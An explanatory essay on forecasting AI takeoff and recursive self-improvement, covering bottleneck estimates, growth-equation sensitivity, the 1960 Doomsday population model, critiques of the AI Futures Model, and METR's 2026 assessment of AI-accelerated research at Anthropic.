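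Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the laboratories bought so much more of it per employee that the estimated elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers was 2.58. Their second model replaces computing power with the number of experiments close to the size of a leading model. Leading models grew so fast that these experiments became more expensive relative to wages. This model gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

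The models disagree about whether a researcher needs a certain amount of computing power or a certain number of large experiments, and better estimates of wages or staff numbers would not settle this. The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. The elasticities would be the same for any constant ratio, but if the ratio changed over the years, both could be wrong. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

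Some models leave out obstacles that are already known. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour can replace human labour, and acknowledges that a shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent an explosion that its equations allow. That would be an unmodelled surprise caused by a well-known obstacle.

Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, data and computing power for training and running models as other possible bottlenecks. They also expect growth spurts, in which AI speeds up one part of the work until that part reaches a ceiling. For example, if the low-level code that runs on a chip is 50% efficient, its efficiency can at most double. They roughly calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise in a standard capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual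 figure has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, but think it has been rising.

Slow tests can also limit progress. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that search for useful hypotheses, with more intelligent agents choosing better ones to test. An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 9.4 units of time when tests were quick and 902 when each test took a hundred times as long. Luuk also shows that if an ordinary agent knows the best choice a tenth of the time and otherwise guesses, a perfect chooser can be at most ten times as fast. The simulation assumes that intelligence can't shorten a test or replace it with a calculation, but a clever researcher can sometimes do both.

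### An unpredictable environment

Greater intelligence may also help less if the world is hard to predict. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, attributes this argument to Monica Anderson and Neil Lawrence. In a complex environment, the number of possibilities grows so fast that looking slightly further ahead takes exponentially more resources. Small measurement errors also grow over time. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend the useful forecast by only 20 days.

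Sotala accepts that these limits are real but sees no reason to think that people are close to them, or that going from below human ability to well above it would take long. Weather forecasting has since provided some support, as human methods had left room for improvement even though the atmosphere is chaotic. In 2023 DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading conventional system on about 90% of the measures its developers tested, and it produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

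Unpredictability is also less of an obstacle when an agent can check its progress. An AI researcher doesn't have to foresee the results of ten experiments in a row, because it can run the first and use the result to choose the second. Unpredictability matters more for a long plan that has to work on the first attempt. But it still increases the number of experiments that AI research needs, which makes a shortage of computing power worse.

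### Familiar cases first

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated how much weight forecasters should give to the record of chips, drugs and dams on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. In *Test Near, Apply Far*, Hanson argued that people should test a theory on familiar cases, where they have plenty of data, before applying it to unfamiliar ones. New theories are easy to invent, and if a theory is about an event that has never happened, it may be years before anyone can show that it is wrong.

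Hanson's own method led to a forecast of fast growth. Hanson estimated that the world economy had doubled about every 900 years under farming and about every 15 years under industry. If the next transition brought a similar jump, the economy would take between a week and a month to double. Hanson expected many firms to share in this growth and doubted that one AI project would suddenly leave the rest of the world behind.

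Yudkowsky replied that past cases are a good guide only when the new case is of the same kind. A student can estimate how long a thesis will take from how long other theses took, but there is no earlier case of a mind redesigning itself, and forecasters will disagree about whether to compare it with farming, industry or the evolution of the human brain. When there is no close precedent, Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes, and accepted that this would give a general direction without precise dates.

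Hanson's estimate rests on very few transitions, so familiarity alone doesn't make it well tested. But his rule is useful for testing parts of Yudkowsky's argument. Although we have no familiar case of takeoff, AI systems have now searched many times for discoveries that human experts had missed, and those cases can show whether the systems find only shortcuts or obstacles as well.

### Discoveries that are limits

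Some discoveries show that less is possible than people thought. No known law prevented a machine that kept accelerating from exceeding any given speed until Einstein's 1905 theory of relativity ruled it out. A superintelligence could refuse the ruinous contract in Yudkowsky's example, but the speed of light would still limit it. Learning about such a limit does an agent no harm and may save it wasted work; it only undermines forecasts that assumed there was no limit.

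In autumn 2026, AI found both a shortcut and a limit in matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers) by the ordinary method takes about n³ operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power that any method can approach. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries.

Many researchers hoped that the exponent of matrix multiplication was exactly 2. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) reported that opinions came down to "a sense of how the world should be". In the blog post *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that it was 2. Aaronson was sceptical, but only because nobody had a strong argument for it.

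Decades of work had brought the known upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent down to 2.371177. OpenAI lowered it to below 2.258 in September and to 9/4, or 2.25, in October, according to Zhou's *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026). Rafael Pass reached the same bound with an explicit algorithm in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026). *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) showed that the ingredients of this kind of proof could not improve on 9/4, though a different approach might.

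On 24 November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no algorithm can multiply matrices with an exponent below 9/4. Maier (2026) explains the strategy in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If some algorithm beat 9/4, one could use it to compress a certain kind of network repeatedly, until the network became smaller than another theorem allows. For n × n matrices, earlier lower bounds had ruled out only methods needing fewer than a fixed multiple of n² multiplications, such as 2.5n², which left an exponent of 2 possible.

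For matrices with 10,000 rows, and ignoring constant factors, lowering the exponent from the old bound of 2.371 to 2.25 cuts the number of operations to about a third. An exponent of 2 would have cut it by another factor of ten, but nothing below 2.25 is possible, so only about a third of the distance from the old bound to 2 was achievable. Progress was therefore faster than forecasters expected if they assumed the old slow pace would continue, but fell short of forecasts that AI would reach 2.

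OpenAI released a similar pair of results about the Fourier transform, a standard calculation in signal processing. Since the 1960s, the known method had needed about N log N steps for N data points. Aaronson reports that the minimum for a standard class of methods is about N times the square root of log N. AI found a method that fast and proved that no method in the class could be much faster.

These two results show that a powerful search for shortcuts can also find limits, but two results from one branch of mathematics can't show how often that happens. They had little direct effect on takeoff because, as Maier notes, the matrix result doesn't change practical computing.

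### Ten routes and one shared obstacle

The gains from selection depend on having an alternative when something goes wrong. Suppose an AI system has ten possible routes to a better successor, and each has an independent one-in-two chance of being blocked. All ten will be blocked only one time in 1,024, or about 0.1% of the time. If there is also a 30% chance of an obstacle common to all ten, then

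chance that every route fails = 0.3 + 0.7 × (1/2)¹⁰,

which is just over 30%. With a thousand routes it would still be 30%.

A forecaster who knows exactly how often each route fails can still badly underestimate the chance that all of them fail. In the example, each route fails 65% of the time, counting both kinds of obstacle. Someone who treated the failures as independent would calculate 0.65¹⁰ and conclude that all ten routes fail only 1.3% of the time. The 65% is correct, so the error comes from assuming independence.

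Repeated failure is evidence of a shared obstacle. If the first five routes are blocked, the chance that such an obstacle exists rises from 30% to 93%. A sensible agent would then stop trying new routes and look for what the blocked ones have in common. It might find a way to remove the obstacle, but having many alternative routes would no longer help.

### Which obstacles a smarter agent can avoid

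A smarter agent is most likely to overcome obstacles that affect only one method. For example, the limit on matrix multiplication does not prevent AI developers from designing systems that need fewer or smaller multiplications. When one component cannot be improved further, researchers can work on another, provided it still has room to improve and matters to the whole system.

A shortage of computing power is harder to avoid because almost every route needs experiments, but an agent might learn more from small ones. Whitfill and Wu point out that a laboratory able to predict full-scale results from experiments a thousandth of the size could run a thousand times as many. Their model holds this ability fixed, so it doesn't affect whether an explosion occurs. If each generation of AI were better at such predictions than the last, the shortage would limit progress less and less. But the benefits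 of some ideas appear only at large scale, so the agent would probably still need some large experiments.

Obstacles that require waiting are harder to overcome. An AI system might design a chip factory in an afternoon, but builders would still have to construct it and suppliers would have to deliver the machines. The system could reduce the delay by choosing a simpler design or finding a use for older chips. It could not get around a physical law or a theorem that applied to the goal itself. A government order to stop all large training runs would block many routes to self-improvement at once.

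The agent may also fail to notice that it is blocked. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of research on recursive self-improvement, that gains in one round don't guarantee gains in the next, and that unreliable feedback can make a system worse as errors accumulate. If the agent judges every new method with the same faulty test, switching methods won't remove the obstacle. To find the fault, it needs a separate way to measure progress, such as checking whether its successors solve new research problems faster.

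## Why small modelling errors become large in equations of self-improvement

In self-improvement, each gain changes how quickly the next one arrives, so an overlooked obstacle or discovery affects every later round as well as its own. Leaving out a factor worth a few percent can therefore make the forecast wrong by more than a few percent, unlike in many other forecasts, where the error stays about the same size as the omitted factor.

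### One equation and three exponents

Let A be an AI system's ability at AI research, starting at 1. The simplest equation for self-improvement is

rate of change of A = A^p.

The exponent p measures how strongly ability feeds back into improvement. If p is 1, doubling ability doubles the rate of improvement, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if p is above 1, each takes less time.

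Dividing both sides by A^p and integrating from the start to time t gives

A = (1 + (1 − p)t)^(1/(1 − p)),

or A = e^t when p is exactly 1. If p is above 1, the bracket shrinks as time passes and reaches zero at t = 1/(p − 1), where A becomes infinite.

| Time | p = 0.9 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
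| 10 | 1,024 | 22,026 | infinite |

Early data hardly separate the three cases, and they are even harder to tell apart when the forecaster also has to estimate the initial speed. Suppose the forecaster adjusts that speed so that all three curves pass through 7.4 at time 2. Up to then, the other two curves stay within about 5% of the exponential, and it would be very hard to measure research ability that accurately. Yet the p = 1.1 curve reaches infinity at time 11, when the exponential is at about 62,000 and the third curve is at about 2,900.

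Nobody expects ability to become infinite. As Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, physicists often treat an infinity in a model as a pointer to where the model must break down and behaviour it leaves out must take over. That behaviour may come from a term too small to notice earlier. Suppose the true equation is exponential growth with a ceiling at one million:

rate of change of A = A − A²/1,000,000.

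The extra term lowers A by less than 0.001% at time 2, by 2% at time 10, and by a factor of almost 500 at time 20. A forecaster with excellent data up to time 2 could not detect the term.

### Where the exponent comes from

Economists have a standard equation for the growth of ideas, and Ord shows how recent models adapt it to AI. Research output depends on the amount of research labour, L, and on how far the field has already advanced:

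rate of change of A = constant × L^λ × A^(1 − β).

Here λ measures how much extra researchers add, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, a fixed stock of chips supplies labour in proportion to A, if A measures how efficiently the AI uses those chips. Substituting A for L gives p = 1 + λ − β, so ability reaches infinity only if λ is larger than β.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses illustrative values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, taken from a working paper by Chan and colleagues, which make p 1.39. But Ord puts λ at 1 or below, because researchers working at the same time duplicate and obstruct one another's work. With λ at 1 and β still at 1.01, p would be 0.99 and the equation would no longer produce an infinity. Changing λ alone may be unfair, since λ and β probably depend on each other. Still, one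 estimate of the ratio λ/β has a 90% range from 0.73 to 2.09, which includes values on both sides of 1, so it is uncertain whether the equation produces an infinity even if its form is right.

### Errors in levels and errors in dates

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) warn in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that under exponential or hyperbolic growth "uncertainty margins rapidly explode", and that the average or median forecast may then be of little use for decisions.

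They estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold, investment 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold. Multiplied together, these make effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, grow about 11-fold a year. But they also cite an estimate of 6-fold a year for algorithms. Because the twofold difference compounds every year, using that figure makes effective compute after ten years 1,024 times as large as it would be with the 3-fold estimate.

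The same change has a much smaller effect on dates. Effective compute would reach ten billion times its starting level after 7.4 years instead of 9.5. The size of the error therefore depends heavily on whether a forecast is about how much effective compute there will be on a given date or about when it will reach a given level, and takeoff forecasts are usually about when.

With feedback, some small errors have large effects. In the equation above, ability becomes infinite at time 5 if p, the strength of the feedback, is 1.2, at 10 if p is 1.1, at 20 if p is 1.05 and at 100 if p is 1.01. The nearer p is to 1, the more a small error in it moves the date. Starting with 1% more ability when p is 1.1 moves the date only from 10 to 9.99. Forecasters should therefore worry much more about the strength of the feedback than about how good today's systems are.

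Genewein and colleagues also expect frictions to turn hyperbolic growth into an S-curve long before it reaches infinity, but nobody knows at what point growth in AI research will start to slow.

### Curves that no exponent can produce

All of this assumes that the rate of improvement is a power of ability. Ord asks what happens if it is some other function of ability, f(A). The time needed for a small gain is the size of the gain divided by f(A), so the total time to reach infinite ability is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity. Ability becomes infinite on a particular date only if that integral is finite.

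The function A log A fails this test, although it grows faster than A. With natural logarithms and a starting ability of 2, the equation gives an ability of about 6.6 at time 1, 168 at time 2 and 1.1 million at time 3. Ability eventually overtakes every exponential but stays finite at all times.

Running the power equation with a thousand values of p will never produce this curve, because every p above 1 gives growth that reaches infinity in finite time, and every other p gives exponential growth or slower. Ord argues that functions like A log A, which fall between exponential and hyperbolic growth, look negligible only to someone who has already assumed a power of A.

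To reach infinity in a finite time, the time for one round of improvement must also shrink towards zero. In the toy model with intervals of 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, infinitely many generations fit into 24 months. If each generation needs an extra three months of experiments, infinitely many no longer fit into any finite time, however much each generation improves on the last. Ord considers this generation time a neglected parameter, since the usual equations treat improvement as continuous and leave it out.

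### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

The best-known failure of such an equation concerned people. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, noted that crowding slows the growth of most animal populations. They proposed that humans are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population is better at overcoming natural hazards and can grow faster. In their equation, population growth depends on population raised to a power, which they fitted to 24 historical estimates running from the time of Christ to 1958. The fitted power was about 2. The solution was

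population = 179 billion ÷ (years left until doomsday)^0.99,

with doomsday in 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. They named Friday, 13 November 2026. The typical error over two thousand years of data was only 7%.

That date has passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive. The equation did well for several decades before it failed:

| Year | Population from the equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
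|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6 |
| 2011 | 12 | 7 |
| 2022 | 45 | 8 |

Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, about halfway between the equation's publication and its predicted doomsday, population was still higher than the equation predicted. But the growth rate had peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968. By 1994 the equation required 3% a year, and the actual rate was about half that. Anyone checking only the total population would have thought the model was sound, even though the feedback it assumed had stopped working about 25 years earlier.

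The equation omitted the fall in birth rates. For most of history, better technology let more children survive, and population grew faster. Later, people in richer and better-educated societies chose to have fewer children, so the same progress began to slow population growth. The margin of 5.5 years covered only uncertainty about the constants, not a change in the sign of the feedback.

This was an unmodelled surprise but hardly an unknown unknown. Von Foerster and colleagues ended by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold families to just above two children, which they thought would be extraordinarily difficult to set up. They had identified the factor that would make their equation fail, but left it out because they couldn't tell from two thousand years of data when it would start to matter.

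A larger population used to produce more ideas, which let the population grow further, until new ideas stopped leading to population growth. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that AI could restart this feedback loop by turning money into researchers, since a company can buy more AI researchers whatever happens to birth rates. The new loop would depend on chips and investment, so it could fail for different reasons.

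### Improvements that arrive at random

Ordinary growth equations treat progress as smooth and give a single date. In October 2026, Li and colleagues instead modelled progress as separate improvements that arrive at random. Each improvement multiplies ability by a fixed amount, and the average wait for the next one shrinks as ability rises. They set p at 1.39 and the initial speed at the equivalent of one doubling every 4.5 months, and stress that the results are illustrations, not forecasts.

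Randomness does not affect whether ability becomes infinite. It always does if p is above 1, and never does otherwise. But the date now has a probability distribution, whose width depends on how lumpy progress is:

| Size of each improvement | Average time to infinity (months) | 90% range (months) | Improvements needed for detection | Average months left at detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | 130 | 10.1 |
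| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 30 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 9 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 5 | 0.3 |

Lucky and unlucky waits largely cancel out over many small improvements, but when there are only a few large ones, a single slow start can delay everything. The lower rows may be more relevant, since two innovations account for much of the measured progress in training language models. For improvements that double ability, the standard deviation of the remaining time stays at about 37% of its average as the date approaches, even for a forecaster who knows every parameter.

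The last two columns concern detection. An observer watches a fixed number of improvements and then decides, with a 5% chance of error either way, whether they are arriving at a steady rate or speeding up. When the acceleration per improvement is small, the number needed scales as that acceleration to the power −2/3, so an acceleration one-eighth as large takes four times as many improvements to detect. If each improvement doubles ability, the observer decides after about 17 months on average, with less than two months left.

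This observer also has advantages that no real one would have, because it sees every improvement and knows both the initial rate and how much each improvement would speed up the next. A real observer, however, could look at evidence that the model leaves out, such as the share of a laboratory's research that AI is doing.

Uncertainty about p can make the average takeoff length infinite even when the median is short. Li and colleagues tried an illustrative distribution matching the 90% range for λ/β, which gives a 74% chance that p is above 1. If it is, the median time to reach infinity is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years, and the average is infinite. This happens because the time is proportional to 1/(p − 1), so it becomes enormous when p is barely above 1. An average takeoff length from a model like this may depend more on how the forecaster treated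 those values of p than on facts about AI.

Finally, Li and colleagues added a fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it in research. Any delay, however short, removes the infinity, which agrees with Ord's point about generation time. Growth is still extremely fast. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of ability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so a system that had reached a thousand times its starting ability would reach a million times 6.4 months later, and a trillion times 6.4 months after that. The result assumes that all feedback passes through the delay, so it doesn't apply if some improvements speed up research immediately.

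### Inside the AI Futures Model

Forecasters who want dates for particular milestones need more than one variable. One of the most detailed attempts comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that became widely known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within about three years. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the model that replaced the one behind the scenario. Its loop has five steps:

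1. Effective compute, the measure of capability, is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software.
2. As effective compute rises, AI takes over more coding tasks. Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments a company can run.
3. AI also gains research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The model gives the median human researcher a taste of 1 and the best in a thousand 3.7.
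4. Taste multiplied by the number of experiments gives research effort, which makes software more efficient. Each further gain takes more effort because ideas become harder to find.
5. More efficient software raises effective compute, and the loop starts again.

The first main milestone is the Automated Coder, which can replace a company's whole coding staff. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which can do all of AI research well enough that a company would choose its AIs working alone over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Later milestones extend up to superintelligence.

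The forecast date of the Automated Coder depends mostly on the trend in AI's time horizon. The evaluation organisation METR measures this as the time a person would need for the longest software tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability. The forecast is very sensitive to how quickly the time horizon doubles, how long it must become, and whether successive doublings speed up. With the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, the Automated Coder arrives five years later, in 2034, if the doubling time stays constant instead of shrinking.

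After that, the most important parameter is how much research taste AI gains from each doubling of effective compute. If taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even with no extra chips and no better coding. The model's developers call this a taste-only singularity. It happens in 38% of simulations with the settings of Eli Lifland, another of the developers. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, whereas in the earlier *AI 2027* model each took about 30% less time.

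Suppose the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings then take just over three years if each is 30% shorter than the last, ten years if all are equal, and 26 years if each is 20% longer. The full model narrows this gap because it also includes growing supplies of chips, but much of the disagreement about takeoff is about the ratio between successive doubling times.

### A curve that always reached infinity

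In 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a critique of the *AI 2027* model for when superhuman coders would arrive. Titotal mainly argued that the model's forecast depended heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

In the version that titotal examined most closely, the forecasters gave about 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take

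4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months,

so the time horizon becomes infinite in under four years wherever it starts. The actual starting point was 15 minutes. On this curve, AI would reach tasks of a month, or about 167 working hours, in 28 months. If the starting point had been 15 nanoseconds, it would have got there in 45. An AI 60 billion times worse would have arrived less than a year and a half later. With doublings that all took 4.5 months, the same handicap would have cost more than 13 years.

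The forecasters had also treated the 10% as exact. And titotal showed that METR's 11 data points did little to determine the curve's shape. Two curves with three adjustable numbers each fitted the data about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of a few months.

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They accepted several errors, agreed that a widely shared graph did not represent the model's typical output, and paid titotal a $500 bounty. But they defended the accelerating curve, especially for long tasks, because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks seems easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. Without the acceleration, they said, the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 would be much lower but still above 10%. They also argued that nobody could yet test every important part of such a model against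 data, and that leaving those parts out would be worse.

Leaving out a factor for lack of data amounts to assuming that it has no effect, which is itself a guess. But an argument that doublings should speed up at some stage is a weak reason to choose a curve that becomes infinite within four years, and METR's data did not favour that curve over the alternative.

The later model supports titotal's general worry about structure. With median settings, it moved the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes about one of those five years to new parameter values and another to slower expected growth in chips and staff. About two more came from a smaller effect of early automation. The old model rested on an unnoticed and wrong assumption that software progress would not get harder, and it contained a bug. The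 remaining year came from including computing power for experiments. By a rough count, three of the five years came from structural changes. This doesn't make the later dates right, and the group sharply shortened its forecasts again in November 2026.

An outsider working in their spare time found several of these problems only after the scenario had reached a very large audience. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test influential takeoff models before governments and investors rely on them, and publish how much the results change with each assumption.

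### Omissions that change the exponent

An omitted factor does most damage if its effect grows with ability. Something that always halves the speed of research doubles every waiting time but leaves p alone. Suppose instead that the drag grows as A^q. Then

rate of change of A = A^p ÷ A^q = A^(p − q).

If p is 1.1, a q of 0.1 is enough to turn explosive growth into exponential growth. Such a drag would only halve the speed of research by the time ability had risen a thousandfold, so a forecaster could easily dismiss it as minor. If p is 1.39, the drag would have to slow research about fifteenfold over the same range to have the same effect. A forecast of explosive growth is therefore much less likely to be overturned by an omitted drag if p is well above 1.

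Several factors that models often leave out could lower the exponent:

- **Data.** The AI Futures Model assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. If useful data becomes scarcer as systems improve, each round will achieve less.
- **Experiments.** The single-variable equations have no separate term for computing power used in experiments. The evidence on whether extra AI labour can make up for a shortage of it is contradictory.
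- **Safety work.** A company might move more of its AI researchers to safety as they become more capable. Li and colleagues calculate that, with p at 1.39, growth would become merely exponential if the share moved reached 47% at ten times the starting ability and 85% at a thousand times. A constant share would only delay the explosion.
- **Bad improvements.** Every improvement in their model is a real one. If some do hidden damage, and such damage becomes more common as systems grow harder to understand, ability could even fall.

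Other omitted effects could raise the exponent. Most models of software progress leave out AI's effect on chip design and on the rest of the economy, which pays for research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes such links and finds that growth becomes explosive if all the feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. The loops could therefore produce explosive growth together even if each is too weak to do so alone. In the paper's simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite output within six years. The exponent would also rise if AI kept learning more from each experiment.

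A government halt doesn't fit this scheme, because it can stop growth at any value of p.

Lifland adjusted the AI Futures Model's output by hand, in both directions, to account for what it leaves out. For the Automated Coder, Lifland moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032 because of possible data shortages and unknown mistakes in the model. For the step from there to superintelligence, Lifland again thought unknown mistakes were a reason to expect slower progress, but gave more weight to feedback from hardware and the economy, which the model omits. Lifland therefore raised the chance of completing that step within three years from 43% to 60%.

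## How recent AI forecasts were surprised

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project updated its model again, and its forecast dates barely changed. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that better methods and evidence had made them "somewhat more confident", but they gave up those dates less than three months later.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo expected the earliest dates in the group, but he gave only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

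The main reason was evidence that AI had made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%, so the result carried more than 4.6 bits of surprise. Someone who forecasts 25 quantities should expect about one result that unlikely, so this could have been bad luck, but the forecasters did not treat it that way.

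### What METR measured

The evidence came from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and they guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

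Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI gives about 1.74 (2^0.8), close to Lifland and colleagues' figure of 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.4 at the high end. Lifland and colleagues put AI's contribution in May at 1.2, so at the low end it would have barely changed in six months.

The public part of METR's case rests mostly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR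 offers two possible explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors'.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the reasons for attributing so much of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can therefore check the acceleration to some extent, but they have to take AI's share of it largely on trust. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

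Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling overall progress would require a much bigger change in the researchers' own work. Cotra is on METR's staff but did not work on the report or see the redacted evidence.

1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, so software must be improving two to three times as fast.
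2. Better software depends on both research labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments stay on trend, labour must rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, the necessary increase may be about tenfold.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about 12 times as fast. That is close to Cotra's estimate, but people are not good at judging how much faster a tool makes them.

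### A wrong number or a missing part

Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of their miss in the model's parameters and its structure but reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading candidate explanations concerns coding by systems close to the Automated Coder milestone.

They also kept the model and its parameter ranges but discarded every simulation that did not match the 1.7-fold speed-up. In the remaining simulations, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. So the model could produce the observed result with some parameter values its developers already considered possible, and the miss may be a parameter error.

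That does not rule out a structural error. If a model omits a factor, selecting simulations that match a result will favour whichever numbers best imitate that factor. In the same way, changing the speed-up factor could make the toy model reproduce 29 months without including experiments. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later, because the simulations they had kept typically had a larger speed-up. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The methods therefore give dates more than a year apart, even though they all use the latest evidence.

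In December 2025, the forecasters pushed their predicted dates later by several years, partly because *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. If METR is right, they revised their dates in the wrong direction.

Other misses from 2026 are easier to classify. For example, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved the median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 after the group found that it had used the wrong doubling time for AI's time horizon. This was a parameter error, which the group fixed by changing the value.

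Cotra had made a similar mistake in January, with a median forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would complete half of software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best model at the time had that success rate on tasks of about five hours. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, and by early March the forecast already looked too low, as Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The past trend had been consistent with either faster or slower growth, and Cotra had chosen a doubling time close to the slower one. But the new measurement was very noisy, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so on its own it was consistent with both rapid progress and almost none.

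### More chips for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, but not faster growth in the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks growth in experiment compute probably explains much of the acceleration. When researchers become more productive, a company has good reason to give them more chips.

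Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which

speed of software progress = constant × labour^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

If computing power for experiments is twice its usual trend, software progress is 2^0.45, or about 1.37, times as fast. Overall progress is only 1.24 times as fast, because it also depends on training compute. The extra computing power could still lower the estimate of AI's role. Doubling overall progress would take about 5.4 times the usual research labour with experiments on trend, but only about 3.1 times with twice the computing power for experiments. Both figures would be higher if the calculation allowed for ideas becoming harder to find. In a follow-up, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

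Tadepalli infers the extra computing power from Anthropic's incentives, not from figures for what the company used. And if Anthropic bought more chips for experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. The distinction between extra computing power and AI labour matters more for what happens next, because a company can move only so many chips from other uses to experiments, whereas AI labour can keep growing as the models improve.

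The forecasters made a parameter error if they only assumed too little computing power for experiments, but a structural error if their model could not represent more productive researchers attracting more chips.

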